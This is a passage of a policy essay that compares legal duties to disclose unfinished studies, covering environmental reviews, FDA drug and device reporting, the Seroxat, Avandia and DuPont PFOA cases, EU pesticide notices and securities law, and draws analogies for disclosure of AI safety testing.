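Suppose an agency was considering a dam and didn't know whether salmon could get past it. If the answer could decide between two sites, the agency had to study the question unless the cost was exorbitant or nobody knew how to find out. In those cases it could go ahead, but its environmental impact statement had to say that the information was missing, explain why it mattered, summarise the existing credible evidence, and estimate the effect using generally accepted scientific methods. In 2020, the Council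 on Environmental Quality replaced "exorbitant" with "unreasonable", which made it easier to justify not doing a study.

The rule requires an agency, at a minimum, to name gaps in its information. Whether it must also wait for an answer depends on the answer's value and cost. The agency must consider even unlikely catastrophes, as long as credible science supports the analysis.

In Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC (1983), the Supreme Court considered how much uncertainty an agency could accept. The NRC had told its licensing boards to assume, when assessing the environmental effects of individual plants, that permanently stored nuclear waste would release no radioactive material. This was uncertain because nobody had yet built a permanent repository. The environmental group NRDC argued that the assumption kept the uncertainty out of licensing decisions.

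The court unanimously upheld the NRC's rule because the agency had examined and disclosed the uncertainties when making it, and had used cautious assumptions elsewhere that could offset an optimistic one about storage. The justices also thought courts should be especially deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. An agency could therefore decide before the research was finished, and even adopt a single working assumption, if it had openly considered that it might be wrong. The ruling offers less support to an agency that adopts a convenient assumption without disclosing the doubts about it.

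The court decided two more cases on the same day in May 1989. Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council concerned a proposed ski resort in Washington State that threatened a herd of migrating mule deer. The effects on the deer were uncertain, and some measures to protect them depended on state and local governments that had not yet agreed to act. A lower court had required the Forest Service to analyse the worst case and have a complete plan for reducing the harm.

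The Supreme Court required neither. In 1986 the council had replaced its demand for a worst-case analysis with the duties described above, because it thought the demand encouraged speculation. The law also allows an agency to make an unwise decision as long as it is an informed one. The Forest Service had to discuss the possible harm and ways to reduce it, but it could approve the resort before anyone had settled the details. Opponents could learn from the statement what was unresolved, but the law gave them no right to an answer before the permit was issued.

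Marsh v. Oregon Natural Resources Council concerned evidence that emerged after an agency had completed its environmental impact statement. While the Army Corps of Engineers was building a dam at Elk Creek in Oregon, state biologists wrote a memorandum suggesting that the dam would harm fish more than the Corps had predicted. Opponents also read a new soil survey as evidence of muddier water downstream, and they wanted the Corps to supplement its impact statement.

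The court held that an agency doesn't have to supplement its statement every time new information appears, because each update could be out of date by the time it was ready and the agency might never reach a decision. But the agency must take a serious look at new information while it still has a meaningful decision to make. It must supplement the statement if the information shows that the remaining work would have significant effects it had not considered. The Corps had asked experts to examine the biologists' claims and had reasonably concluded that they showed no such effects, so it could continue.

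Marsh is the clearest case on pending studies. A study doesn't stop a project just by existing, and neither does a new result that the agency examines and reasonably finds unimportant. But the agency must keep examining new results after it publishes its environmental review. If the salmon study finishes while the dam is half built and shows that the fish can't get past it, the agency can't rely on having honestly called the question open a year earlier.

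### The changes of 2023 and 2025

In the Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023, Congress narrowed agencies' duty to do research for environmental reviews. When deciding what level of review a project needs, an agency doesn't have to undertake new scientific or technical research unless the research is essential to a reasoned choice among alternatives and its cost and time are not unreasonable. The act also generally gives agencies two years to finish a full impact statement, though they can extend the deadline.

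Agencies can now explicitly cite time as a reason not to wait for research, so an agency could decline to begin a five-year salmon study even if the study were cheap. But the provision concerns new research that the agency would have to undertake. It doesn't authorize an agency to ignore a study it already has or to hide one that is under way. Reading or mentioning such a study would cost the agency much less than starting a new one.

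In February 2025, the Council on Environmental Quality announced that it was withdrawing all its rules under the National Environmental Policy Act, including its rule on missing information. The withdrawal took effect in April. President Trump had ordered the council to propose it, and an appeals court had recently questioned whether the council had ever had the authority to issue binding rules. The withdrawal is therefore poor evidence that requiring agencies to identify missing information had failed in practice. Agencies still have to comply with the act, but how they handle missing information now depends more on their own procedures.

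A month later, in Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, the Supreme Court told judges to defer more to agencies' environmental reviews. The case concerned a planned 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. A lower court had overturned the railway's approval, partly because the agency had not fully analysed the effects of more oil drilling and refining elsewhere. The Supreme Court held that the agency didn't have to assess the effects of those separate projects, and that courts should give agencies wide latitude to decide how much detail to include.

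The court added that a flaw in an impact statement doesn't necessarily invalidate the approval. A challenger could therefore prove that a statement was incomplete because it omitted a pending salmon study, and still lose. To overturn the approval, they would probably also need to give the court some reason to believe that the study might have led the agency to reject the dam.

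## What must makers of medicines and medical devices report about studies still running?

A drug company has to report on a study while it is running, because volunteers are already taking the drug. A company testing a new arthritis pill in the United States, for example, must send the FDA a series of reports from the first trial until long after approval, and the most urgent are due within a week.

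### Safety reports during the trials

The shortest deadlines are in section 312.32 of the federal drug rules, eCFR's *IND safety reporting*. An IND is the application a company files before testing a new drug on people. The company must promptly review all safety information it receives from any source, including animal studies, unpublished papers and reports from foreign regulators. If it finds a potential serious risk, it must tell the FDA and every doctor running a trial of the drug within 15 days. If an unexpected reaction kills a volunteer or puts one at immediate risk of death, and there is evidence that the drug caused it, the company must report it within seven days of first hearing of it.

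The amount of evidence needed to trigger a report depends on how common the problem is. A single case of serious liver injury can be enough, because such injuries are uncommon and drugs are a well-known cause. Heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis, so one heart attack in a trial of an arthritis drug is weak evidence that the drug caused it. But the company must report if a combined analysis of the trial shows more heart attacks in the group taking the drug. It must also report findings from animal tests and other organisations' studies if they suggest a significant risk to people. The company may therefore have to report a bad interim result within 15 days, even if the trial has two years left.

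Those 15 days begin when the company determines that the information qualifies for reporting, although a plain-language FDA summary counts them from when the company first receives the information. As the regulation is worded, a slow analysis delays the deadline, as it does under the NRC's two-day rule. The drug rule allows less delay than the NRC's, because the company must promptly investigate all the safety information it receives.

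The rule also lets a company report a reaction without admitting that the drug caused it. This makes it easier for a cautious legal department to approve a report when the evidence of a link is weak. California's SB 53 has no similar protection for an AI developer that wants to publish an early, uncertain result.

### Who sees interim results

If a trial is designed to count heart attacks or deaths, the company ordinarily leaves them out of these rapid reports and follows the trial's plan for reporting them. In many large trials, only a data monitoring committee and the statistician who prepares its figures compare the two groups before the trial ends. The committee is a small group of doctors and statisticians independent of the company. American rules require a committee only for certain emergency research on patients who can't consent, but companies commonly appoint one when a trial could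 reveal deaths or serious harm.

No one else sees the interim results, because knowing them could distort the trial. If doctors learned that the pill was slightly ahead, they might stop assigning patients to the placebo, and patients on the placebo might drop out. The company could be tempted to change what the trial measures. Checking the results repeatedly also makes a false positive more likely. If the pill does nothing, the usual test wrongly finds a difference 5% of the time. Researchers who apply that test at five evenly spaced points during the trial, and stop at the first positive result, will wrongly find a difference about 14% of the time. Committees therefore demand stronger evidence for stopping early. One common rule is to stop only if a difference as large as the one observed would arise by chance less than once in a thousand trials.

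The committee can recommend that the company continue the trial, change it or stop it. In December 2006, the committee for a trial of Pfizer's cholesterol drug torcetrapib told the company that 82 patients taking the drug had died, compared with 51 in the other group. Pfizer stopped the trial the same day. Its executives had praised the drug to investors two days earlier, and could do so honestly because they hadn't seen the figures.

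An AI developer could use a similar committee for the virus trial. The committee would review the results at fixed points and could advise the board to delay a release, while the staff running the trial would not see those results. A drug committee mainly protects the trial's own volunteers, but a dangerous model would mostly harm people outside the trial, so the developer would have to instruct its committee to consider them too. The developer would also have to tell readers of the safety case that the trial and the committee exist.

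### Yearly reports and the application for approval

The company also reports once a year on its whole research programme. Regulators in several regions accept a common format, the Development Safety Update Report, which the International Council for Harmonisation set out in its guideline E2F. The report lists every trial that was running or finished during the year, so a pending study appears even if nobody has seen any data. The company describes important safety findings from both running and finished trials, but usually does not have to identify the treatment groups in a running trial.

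Like an Anthropic risk report, the yearly report has a cut-off date for evidence, and the company then has 60 days to submit it. The format includes a section for late-breaking information, where the company describes important safety findings that arrive while it is writing. An AI developer could add such a section with little extra work. It could then disclose a bad result that arrived the day after the cut-off without waiting months for the next report.

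When the company applies to sell the pill, section 314.50 requires it to describe and analyse any other relevant data it has received from any source, including unpublished papers and trials of the pill for other uses. The FDA's *Center for Drug Evaluation and Research*, a chapter on the agency's enforcement work in 2008, reports that the agency warned Replidyne for failing to describe such data adequately and for refusing to let inspectors see raw data.

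Four months after applying to the FDA for approval of a drug, a company must send a safety update with any new information that could reasonably affect the warnings on the label. It must send another if it resubmits the application after the FDA declines to approve the drug, and whenever the agency asks. Results from a trial that was still running when the company applied can therefore change the FDA's decision.

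| Stage | What the company reports | Who receives it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials | Unexpected suspected reactions that are fatal or life-threatening | FDA | 7 days after first hearing of them |
| Trials | Other potential serious risks | FDA and the doctors running trials | 15 days after deciding that they qualify |
| Trials | Yearly report listing running and finished trials | Regulators | 60 days after the cut-off |
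| Application pending | New safety information that could affect the label | FDA | 4 months after applying, on resubmission and on request |
| After approval | Serious and unexpected reactions | FDA | 15 days |
| After approval | Annual report on the drug, including research | FDA | 60 days after the anniversary of approval |

The annual report after approval includes summaries of unpublished trials the company has completed. It is slower to include some research because the rule treats a trial as completed only a year after it ends. The company must still report an urgent safety finding to the FDA sooner, under the other rules.

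### What a device maker should know

For medical devices that need full approval, such as pacemakers, the law also covers information that the applicant has overlooked. The statute, in govinfo's *Food and Drugs*, requires an application to contain full reports of information about safety studies that has been published, that the applicant knows about, or that "should reasonably be known" to it. Section 814.20(b)(8) of the FDA's rules applies the same standard to any other relevant data, information or report from any foreign or domestic source. The applicant must identify, discuss and analyse this material.

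If a pacemaker company's laboratory in Germany found that a wire tends to break, the company would have great difficulty arguing that it could not reasonably have known, even if the American team writing the application hadn't heard about it. SB 53, by contrast, leaves unclear whose knowledge counts. The device standard gives a company a reason to search its own records before it applies. The word "reasonably" still leaves room for argument, particularly about research by others that the company could have found only with a lot of effort.

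Section 814.20 also requires the company to update its application, while the FDA is considering it, with new information from "ongoing or completed studies" that could reasonably affect the agency's judgement of the device. The first update is due three months after the FDA files the application. Updates must follow the study's own plan for reporting data, so the company doesn't have to reveal results that the plan keeps hidden until the study ends.

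Under the device rules' definitions, as reproduced by eCFR, an omission may also be a false statement of material fact if it would lead a reasonable person to a particular conclusion about the device's safety, even if nobody meant to mislead. If the pacemaker company described its tests of the wire but left out the breakages, that omission could qualify.

### Public registers and late results

Almost everything described so far goes to the regulator. The public can learn about ongoing trials mainly from registers such as the US government's ClinicalTrials.gov. Under a 2007 law, whoever is responsible for a covered trial must register it within 21 days of enrolling the first volunteer and state its main outcome. The law leaves out the earliest trials, which mostly test whether people can tolerate a drug. Many medical journals won't publish a trial unless the researchers registered it before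 enrolling anyone. ClinicalTrials.gov keeps old versions of each entry, so readers can see whether a company later changed the main outcome, as happened in some of the antidepressant articles.

Trial results are generally due a year after researchers collect the last data on the main outcome. A company seeking its first approval for a drug can delay them for up to two more years. The delay keeps competitors from seeing unfinished commercial work, but anyone can see that the trial exists and ask about it.

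Many organisations miss the deadline for reporting results. In a 2020 Lancet study of 4,209 trials whose results were due, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre found that 41% had met the deadline and 64% had posted results at all. Their data run to September 2019, so compliance may have changed since. The law allows fines of $10,000 a day, before adjustment for inflation, if results are still overdue after a warning. At the time of the study the FDA had never imposed one, and it sent its first formal notice of noncompliance only in April 2021. Even with little enforcement, a register lets outsiders count the missing results, which they can't do for AI safety research.

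### Seroxat and the gap in British law

The antidepressant paroxetine is sold as Seroxat in Britain and Paxil in the United States. Its maker, GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), ran nine trials of it in people under 18 over eight years, according to Medical News Today. GSK had no approval to market it for that age group, but doctors could prescribe it on their own responsibility. In June 2003, Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, advised doctors not to give it to depressed patients under 18 because of evidence that it increased suicidal behaviour. The MHRA then investigated whether GSK had withheld that evidence.

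GSK said that nobody had killed themselves in the trials and that no single trial had shown a clinically meaningful increase in suicidal thinking or attempts. GSK and the MHRA agreed that the risk appeared only when researchers looked at all the trials together.

For example, suppose nine trials each have 100 patients on the drug and 100 on a placebo, and in each trial three patients on the drug and one on the placebo attempt suicide. If the drug made no difference, four attempts would split three to one or worse against it about 31% of the time, so no single trial looks alarming. Together, the trials have 27 attempts on the drug and nine on the placebo, and chance would produce a split at least that bad only about once in 500 times. A company that judges each study separately could decide in good faith that none is material and still miss the danger. The current American rule on trial safety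 reports covers pooled analyses of several studies, but only if someone has done the pooling.

The MHRA spent more than four years on the case. According to a press report republished by PLG Group, GSK handed over 103 documents after negotiations with its lawyers, and its officers refused to be interviewed under caution. On 6 March 2008, a health minister told Parliament that government prosecutors saw no realistic prospect of a conviction. She attributed part of the difficulty to weaknesses in EU law on what safety information companies had to give regulators (Hansard, *Written Statements*, 2008). Outsourcing-Pharma's *No joy for MHRA but tighter rules for pharma following Seroxat probe* (2008) also reports that the legislation in force during the trials was not strong or comprehensive enough.

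The main legal problem was that GSK had tested Seroxat on patients outside the terms of the drug's British authorisation. The MHRA's lawyers doubted that the duty to report adverse reactions covered such trials. The legal blog Head of Legal disputed their reading and questioned their view that Seroxat was not authorised for children at all. *Seroxat and the suppression of clinical trial data* (McGoey and Jackson, 2009) describes the outcome as a regulatory failure and examines how legal ambiguity contributed to it. The matter never went to court, so no judge settled the point.

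GlaxoSmithKline said in its *GSK statement on MHRA investigation* (2008) that it had acted "properly and responsibly" and had told regulators when it identified a potential increased risk. The MHRA's chief executive, Kent Woods, thought it should have reported sooner. He wrote to GSK that he would have thought that duty was self-evident, but that it now needed "the unambiguous force of law".

*The Medicines for Human Use (Marketing Authorisations Etc.) Amendment Regulations 2008* (UK Government, 2008), which went to Parliament in December, made clear that companies must also report information from clinical trials outside the terms of a drug's authorisation. They must provide any other information relevant to a drug's benefits and risks "as soon as is reasonably practicable". This wording can cover a trial that is still running, but it sets no deadline in days.

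The regulations also made it an offence for a company to withhold the results of paediatric trials of an authorised drug for more than six months after the trials end. Companies had until 29 June 2009 to hand over paediatric studies they knew of that had ended before 26 January 2007, including those with disappointing results. An AI law could include a similar provision, since a duty that covered only new studies would not require a developer to disclose its earlier findings.

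In 2004, New York's attorney general sued GSK over its paediatric data on paroxetine. Pink Sheet's *U.K. declines to prosecute GSK over paroxetine data* reports that the company settled by agreeing to post online summaries of studies of all its products.

### Avandia and the missing annual reports

Researchers soon used those summaries to study another GSK product, the diabetes drug Avandia. In May 2007, the cardiologist Steven Nissen and the statistician Kathy Wolski combined the results of 42 trials, many of which they found through GSK's online register. They estimated that Avandia raised the odds of a heart attack by 43%, though the increase could plausibly have been as small as 3%.

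GSK was still running a large trial called RECORD, which European regulators had requested because they were worried about the drug's effects on the heart. It published interim results in June to answer Nissen and Wolski. Patients on Avandia were 8% more likely to be hospitalized or die from cardiovascular causes, but the margin of error ran from 11% less likely to 31% more likely. When the trial finished in 2009, that difference had disappeared. The interim results had also shown about twice the rate of heart failure, and the final results confirmed this. Early results can be less reliable for small effects than for large ones, so an author who discloses them should give the margin of error.

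In August 2007, FDA inspectors visited GSK's American headquarters to check its reports on Avandia (rosiglitazone), and the agency sent GSK a warning letter the following March. PharmaTimes' *FDA hits GSK with warning letter over Avandia study data* reports that GSK left data from 11 clinical studies out of its annual reports between 2001 and 2007, and did not tell the agency about nine others until September 2007. According to Healio's *GlaxoSmithKline received FDA warning letter about rosiglitazone* (2008), more than ten of the studies with missing data were ongoing.

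GSK replied that the omissions mostly concerned the start and progress of trials and summaries of final data. It pointed out that it had often given the FDA the information in other documents, that ClinicalTrials.gov listed the start of some of the trials, and that inspectors had not faulted its reporting of individual adverse events (GlaxoSmithKline, 2008). It had also sent a corrected report in September 2007, two months before the FDA added a heart attack warning to the label.

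The FDA concluded that GSK "lacked appropriate knowledge of the studies associated with Avandia", according to the letter as quoted by In Vivo Blog (2008). The blog read the letter as describing mistakes rather than deliberate concealment, which seems the fairest reading of the evidence at that point. A company can fail to disclose a study because nobody keeps a complete list, and its regulator may then reasonably wonder what else is missing. The FDA told GSK to check its reporting for every drug it marketed, and later judged the company's corrective steps adequate.

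In July 2012, GSK pleaded guilty to three criminal charges, one of which was failing to report data on Avandia to the FDA. The missing data came from studies that included some done after approval and two that GSK had begun in response to European regulators' concerns about the drug's effects on the heart. US Department of Justice's *GlaxoSmithKline Pleads Guilty and is Sentenced to Pay One Billion Dollars* (2012) acknowledges that GSK had given the FDA the data "in other forms". The offence was leaving the data out of the annual reports, which the agency uses to spot safety trends. An official who has to gather data from separate letters and web pages can easily miss one. The nuclear Appeal Board had a similar worry when it wanted a reactor's open problems explained in a single document.

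The court fined GSK $242.6 million for this charge, more than 200 times the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53. The whole settlement was $3 billion, but most of it concerned other conduct, such as promoting drugs for unapproved uses. The other two charges were for misbranding Paxil and another antidepressant, Wellbutrin. The government also alleged that GSK had helped publish an article that presented a failed trial of Paxil in under-18s as a success, and had not released data from two other failed trials. The US Department of Justice's *GlaxoSmithKline to Plead Guilty and Pay $3 Billion to Resolve Fraud Allegations* notes that the civil claims, including one that GSK misled doctors about Avandia's safety, remained allegations.

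As part of the deal, GSK agreed to publish all its studies in humans, whatever the results, along with the final trial plans. Its board and its US president had to certify every year that the company was complying. Delery, who led the Justice Department's civil division, said GSK would pay $20,000 for each day a certification was late. These terms gave senior people at GSK a personal reason to ask whether the list of studies was complete.

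In 2013, the FDA lifted most of its restrictions on Avandia after experts re-examined the RECORD data and did not find the increase in heart attacks that Nissen and Wolski had reported. GSK's conviction stood, because the law had required the company to report the studies whether or not they showed the drug was dangerous.

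## What must makers of chemicals and pesticides report?

Chemical companies often keep studying a product for decades after they start selling it, while workers and customers breathe it in or touch it. Regulators have tried to learn about this research by making companies report results that look dangerous, list the studies they are running, or give notice of a study before it starts.

### Reporting a warning sign

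Under section 8(e) of the US Toxic Substances Control Act, anyone who makes, processes or distributes a chemical must immediately tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) if they obtain information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical poses a substantial risk of injury. In its guidance, EPA (2003) interprets "immediately" as within 30 days. It tells companies not to wait for conclusive evidence and to report preliminary results from unfinished studies where appropriate.

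Suppose a company is testing its solvent on rats for two years. After one year, researchers examine some of the rats and find significantly more benign tumours than in the untreated group. Under EPA's question-and-answer page *Toxic Substances Control Act Section 8(e)*, the company should report the tumours now, without waiting another year to see whether they become malignant. It should report them even if it doubts that the rats' tumours predict harm to people, and even if the solvent is useful.

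The 2003 guidance also specifies whose knowledge counts, which SB 53 leaves unclear. A company has the information as soon as any employee who can appreciate its significance has it. Those employees must also report it personally, unless the company has set up a procedure for handling such information. Under that procedure, the company should tell the employee in writing whether it informed EPA and, if it didn't, that the employee has a right to do so. With a similar rule for AI, a researcher who knew about the smaller virus trial would at least learn that her managers hadn't reported it to the regulator.

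The duty in the act is binding, but the guidance isn't. Companies don't have to search for information, but EPA does not excuse negligence or deliberate avoidance. Independent laboratories have no duty to report, so a laboratory that finds the tumours can tell the solvent maker and leave the reporting to it.

The duty covers only bad results, so the evidence EPA receives may make a chemical look more harmful than it is, whereas the antidepressant journals made drugs look more effective than they were. Suppose companies run 20 studies of a harmless solvent, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is 64%, and EPA could receive that result without hearing about the clean ones.

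Section 6(a)(2) of the US pesticide law creates a similar duty for companies that have registered a pesticide. The detailed rules, in eCFR's *Reporting Requirements for Risk/Benefit Information*, leave less to the company's judgement. For example, a company must report a toxicity result if it shows harm at a lower dose than any study the regulator already has, or in a different organ or species. An AI law could likewise require a report whenever a trial shows that a model helps people with less experience than those helped in any earlier trial.

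The pesticide rules also specify when a company must report results from an unfinished study. Once researchers have completed the testing and a preliminary analysis, the company has 90 days to finish the final analysis of a short study, or a year for a long one. After that, it must report any preliminary results that it would have to report from a finished study. If animals in a running study are already suffering serious effects that the pesticide may well have caused, the company must report those effects once it has known about them for 30 days.

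A company that stops a study early must tell EPA and give the reason, if information about the study was or would have been reportable. People can disagree about whether a study meets this condition, since nobody knows what an abandoned study would have found.

Managers also can't withhold an unwelcome result just by calling it a mistake. Every author the company can reach must first agree in writing that the analysis was wrong. The company must report a reportable result even if a journal is about to publish it. Conclusions and opinions from the company's own experts count as information too, so a rule like this might cover the red-teamers' doubt in our AI example.

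### DuPont and PFOA

DuPont made Teflon at a plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia, using perfluorooctanoic acid (PFOA), a chemical that stays in the human body for years. In 1981, after an animal study by its supplier 3M suggested that PFOA might cause birth defects, DuPont tested the blood of pregnant workers and found that at least one had passed PFOA to her baby. By the mid-1980s the company had also found PFOA in local drinking water. EPA learned of the 1981 finding only in 2001, from a lawyer suing DuPont on behalf of people living near the plant.

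EPA eventually alleged eight violations, seven of them under section 8(e). WaterWorld's *DuPont to pay $16.5 million to settle EPA case over Teflon chemical* reports that these seven concerned human health, environmental contamination and animal toxicity studies. DuPont had obtained the information between 1981 and 2004.

In December 2005 DuPont agreed to pay a $10.25 million penalty and spend $6.25 million on environmental projects. EPA (2005) called the penalty the largest civil administrative penalty it had ever obtained under an environmental law. DuPont admitted no liability, and a spokesperson said the company had interpreted the reporting requirements differently from EPA, according to *DuPont PFOA Settlement Includes $16.5 Million in Fines, Upgrades* (2005).

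A company can often interpret "substantial risk" in a way that lets it stay silent. The 1981 result showed that PFOA could reach a fetus, but not that it had injured one. DuPont could therefore decide that it had nothing to report, and EPA couldn't dispute a judgement about a result it had never seen. If DuPont had been required to list the blood tests when it began them, EPA could have asked for the results within months.

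The penalty came to about $1.3 million per violation, and DuPont paid it 24 years after the first finding. SB 53's maximum is not much lower, at $1 million. A company that expected a similar fine and thought it might never be caught would have little financial reason to report a doubtful result that could threaten an important product.

EPA had already invited companies in 1991 to search their files and hand over results they should have reported earlier. It set a fixed scale of penalties and capped each company's total, which made it less risky to admit past omissions. The program covered studies of toxic effects. A planned second phase on environmental contamination might have uncovered findings like DuPont's water tests, but EPA dropped it because it was substantially changing its guidance on the subject.

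### Listing studies under way

Under section 8(d) of the same act, EPA can require companies to list studies that do not have results yet. The rules, in eCFR's *Health and Safety Data Reporting*, apply only to chemicals EPA has named. In December 2024, for example, EPA asked for unpublished studies on 16 substances, including benzene and vinyl chloride.

If EPA named the solvent in our example, its maker would normally have 60 days to send copies of its unpublished studies and a list of those still running. The list gives each study's purpose, the kinds of data it will collect, its start and expected completion dates, and the laboratory doing the work. The company must send EPA each listed study within 30 days of finishing it, whatever the result. In the meantime, EPA can ask for a preliminary report and may subpoena it if the company doesn't provide it.

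The company must therefore disclose the rat study even if it thinks the tumours are harmless. It must also list unpublished studies it knows about but doesn't have, and name anyone it knows has a copy. EPA can then ask whoever has the study for it.

But the duty to list new studies usually lasts only 60 days, and EPA can extend it to two years at most. If the period began on March 1 and the company started another rat study in May, it would have to list that study only if EPA had extended the period. A register for AI models, by contrast, would need new entries for as long as developers kept testing them.

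The company's search can also be narrow, because it has to look only where it normally keeps such records and in the files of staff who keep them or advise on health and environmental effects. A worrying result in another department's files could go unreported. Under the same rule, an AI developer might search its safety team's records and miss a finding by the team that builds its products.

### Giving notice before a study starts

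Article 32b of the EU's General Food Law requires companies to notify the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) of studies they commission or carry out to support applications that EFSA has to assess, such as those for pesticides and food additives. The duty has applied since March 27, 2021, according to the consultancy CIRS Group. Companies must give the study's title and scope, the name of the laboratory, and the start and planned completion dates. EFSA's instructions require them to do this before the study starts, according to FoodChain ID, another consultancy.

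Companies that break these rules face a delay. An application is invalid if it relies on a study that the company, without a good reason, notified late or not at all. The company can notify the study and apply again, but the new assessment begins only six months later. A company that notifies a study and then leaves it out of the application faces a similar delay.

If a new pesticide would bring in €5 million a month, a six-month delay would cost the company €30 million in sales, well above DuPont's whole settlement. The authorities could impose the delay without proving that the company meant to hide anything.

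The company could still run a study without telling EFSA and never mention it if the result was bad. The study would then appear in neither the company's notices nor its application, so the EU requires laboratories to notify EFSA of studies too. EFSA can compare the two sets of notices and ask about any study that only the laboratory reported. Laboratories outside the EU have this duty only where an international agreement provides for it. The 2019 reform that created Article 32b also directed the European Commission to send experts to check whether laboratories were complying.

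AI developers run most of their tests on their own computers, so a regulator would often have no second set of notices to compare with the developer's. Outside evaluators could report the tests they run, but many of the most worrying findings may come from experiments that only the developer's staff know about.

EFSA also publishes the Article 32b notices only after it receives the company's application. A company that finds a serious problem may never apply, so the public might never learn about the study, even if people were using the same substance in another product or country.

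### Studies that reached only one regulator

A company may give a study to one regulator but not another. Axel Mie and Christina Rudén of Stockholm University examined this problem in *Non-disclosure of developmental neurotoxicity studies obstructs the safety assessment of pesticides in the European Union* (2023). In developmental neurotoxicity studies, researchers typically give a pesticide to pregnant rats and then examine their offspring's brains and behaviour. Mie and Rudén found 35 such studies that companies had submitted to EPA and looked for each one in the EU's files on the same pesticides. The companies had not submitted nine of them, about a quarter, to the EU authorities at the same time.

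They found that seven of the nine studies had affected EU decisions or could have, for instance by lowering the amount of a pesticide that officials considered safe. Their method could find only studies that at least one regulator had received, so it doesn't show how many studies companies gave to neither regulator.

Manufacturers including Bayer and Syngenta replied that they had complied with EU requirements. Mie and Rudén thought the law had already required companies to submit the studies. Even if the companies were right about the law, EU officials were judging the danger to children's brains without studies that US officials had.

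The missing studies were older than Article 32b, which might not have covered them anyway. A company could say that it had commissioned a study for EPA rather than to support an EU application, and a laboratory in the United States might have no duty to notify EFSA. Mie and Rudén recommended that EU authorities compare their files with those of regulators elsewhere and check applications against laboratories' lists of studies.

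AI regulators could do the same. From 2027, a large developer may have to send documents about the same model to the EU's AI Office and to state offices in California and New York. If confidentiality rules allowed officials to compare the documents, they could notice that the smaller virus trial appeared in only one set.

### Comparing the burdens

| Duty | What it catches best | What it can miss | Main burden on the company |
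|---|---|---|---|
| Report warning signs | Alarming results, including early ones | Clean results, and bad ones that the company explains away | Deciding within weeks whether a result is serious enough |
| List studies under way | Studies of chemicals the regulator has chosen | Other chemicals, and studies that start after the reporting period | Searching files and sending short entries |
| Give notice before starting | Studies meant for an application, whatever they find | Studies for other purposes, and products the company abandons | A notice for every study, with a long delay if it forgets one |

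Filing a notice adds very little work to a two-year rat study. An AI developer can change a prompt and rerun a test in an afternoon, so a separate notice for every run would give the regulator too many entries to review. One notice for the virus trial, or for a planned series of tests that supports a key claim, would be much more useful and take little effort.

However, EPA can't learn from a notice that a study is going badly. It can ask for early results from a listed study, but it has to guess when to ask. Because companies must report warning signs without being asked, EPA doesn't have to rely on those guesses. If a company has reported no warning signs, EPA can check the studies on the list.

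## When does silence about a study mislead investors?

American courts have decided for decades when a company may keep quiet about unfinished research, mostly in suits investors brought after bad news came out. These cases became directly relevant to frontier AI when Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. They may also guide courts on California's SB 53, whose ban on misleading statements uses language similar to that of securities law.

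Investors who sue a company for misleading them usually do so under Rule 10b-5, a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulation. The rule forbids a company to make an untrue statement of a material fact, or to leave out a material fact if the omission makes its statements misleading. Investors must also show that the company meant to deceive them or was reckless.

### Which findings are material?

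In TSC Industries v. Northway (1976), the Supreme Court held that an omitted fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. The fact must significantly alter the "total mix" of available information, but it need not have changed the shareholder's decision.

The court applied this test to Rule 10b-5 in Basic v. Levinson (1988). Basic, an industrial company, had falsely denied in three public statements that it was in merger talks. Shareholders who sold before it announced the merger missed the higher price. Basic argued that the talks were immaterial until the two companies had agreed on a price and structure. The court disagreed and held that whether an uncertain event is material depends on how likely it is and how much it would matter to the company.

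That way of weighing uncertain events came from a 1968 appeals court case about unfinished exploration. In November 1963, the mining company Texas Gulf Sulphur drilled a single hole in Ontario and found remarkably rich copper and zinc. Some insiders bought shares before the company announced the discovery the following April. One hole couldn't prove there was a mine, but the court held that the result was material because the find could be so valuable. It also treated the insiders' purchases as evidence that they thought the result was important.

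Suppose an AI developer worth $1 trillion sees bad interim results from its virus trial. It estimates a 10% chance that the final results will make it withdraw its main model, which would cost it $200 billion. The expected loss is $20 billion, or 2% of the company's value, and a reasonable investor would probably want to know. If the chance were one in 10,000, the expected loss would be $20 million and most investors wouldn't care. Courts don't set a numerical threshold, but an unlikely result can still be material if the potential loss is large enough.

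Early results also don't have to be statistically significant for silence about them to mislead investors. In Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano (2011), several doctors and researchers had linked Zicam, a cold remedy that brought in about 70% of Matrixx's sales, to patients losing their sense of smell. Matrixx kept telling investors that the product had strong prospects. The Supreme Court rejected the company's argument that the reports were immaterial because there were too few to show a statistically significant risk.

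In Matrixx v. Siracusano, the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the argument that reports of a drug's side effects can be material to investors only if they are statistically significant. Doctors and regulators often act on weaker evidence, so investors can reasonably care about it too. But the court didn't make every complaint material, since some people who use a cold remedy will lose their sense of smell by coincidence. Judges have to consider the source, content and context of the reports. In this case, medical experts had told Matrixx about a plausible danger in its most important product.

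### Opinions about safety

A safety case contains many opinions, such as "we believe the risk is very low". In Omnicare v. Laborers District Council (2015), the Supreme Court considered when an opinion can mislead investors. Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, had told investors it believed its contracts complied with the law. The government later sued Omnicare, alleging it had taken kickbacks from drug makers.

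The court held that a sincere opinion isn't an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. But investors assume that a company has a reasonable basis for its opinion. If Omnicare hadn't consulted a lawyer, or had ignored its lawyers' advice, its statement could have been misleading even if its managers believed it.

The company didn't have to disclose every contrary fact. The court gave the example of one junior lawyer who doubts that a practice is legal when six senior colleagues approve it. A reasonable investor expects some disagreement behind an opinion. By the same reasoning, an AI developer that calls its testing adequate could probably leave out one red-teamer's doubts. It would face a much greater legal risk if it left out objections from most of the red team.

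### Half-truths, pure omissions and share offerings

A company can stay silent about a material finding if nothing it has said makes the silence misleading. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024). Macquarie owned a business that stored high-sulphur fuel oil. In 2016 a United Nations agency adopted a limit on sulphur in shipping fuel, which threatened demand for the oil, but Macquarie didn't discuss the limit in its public offering documents. In 2018 it announced that its customers had booked less storage, and its shares fell 41%.

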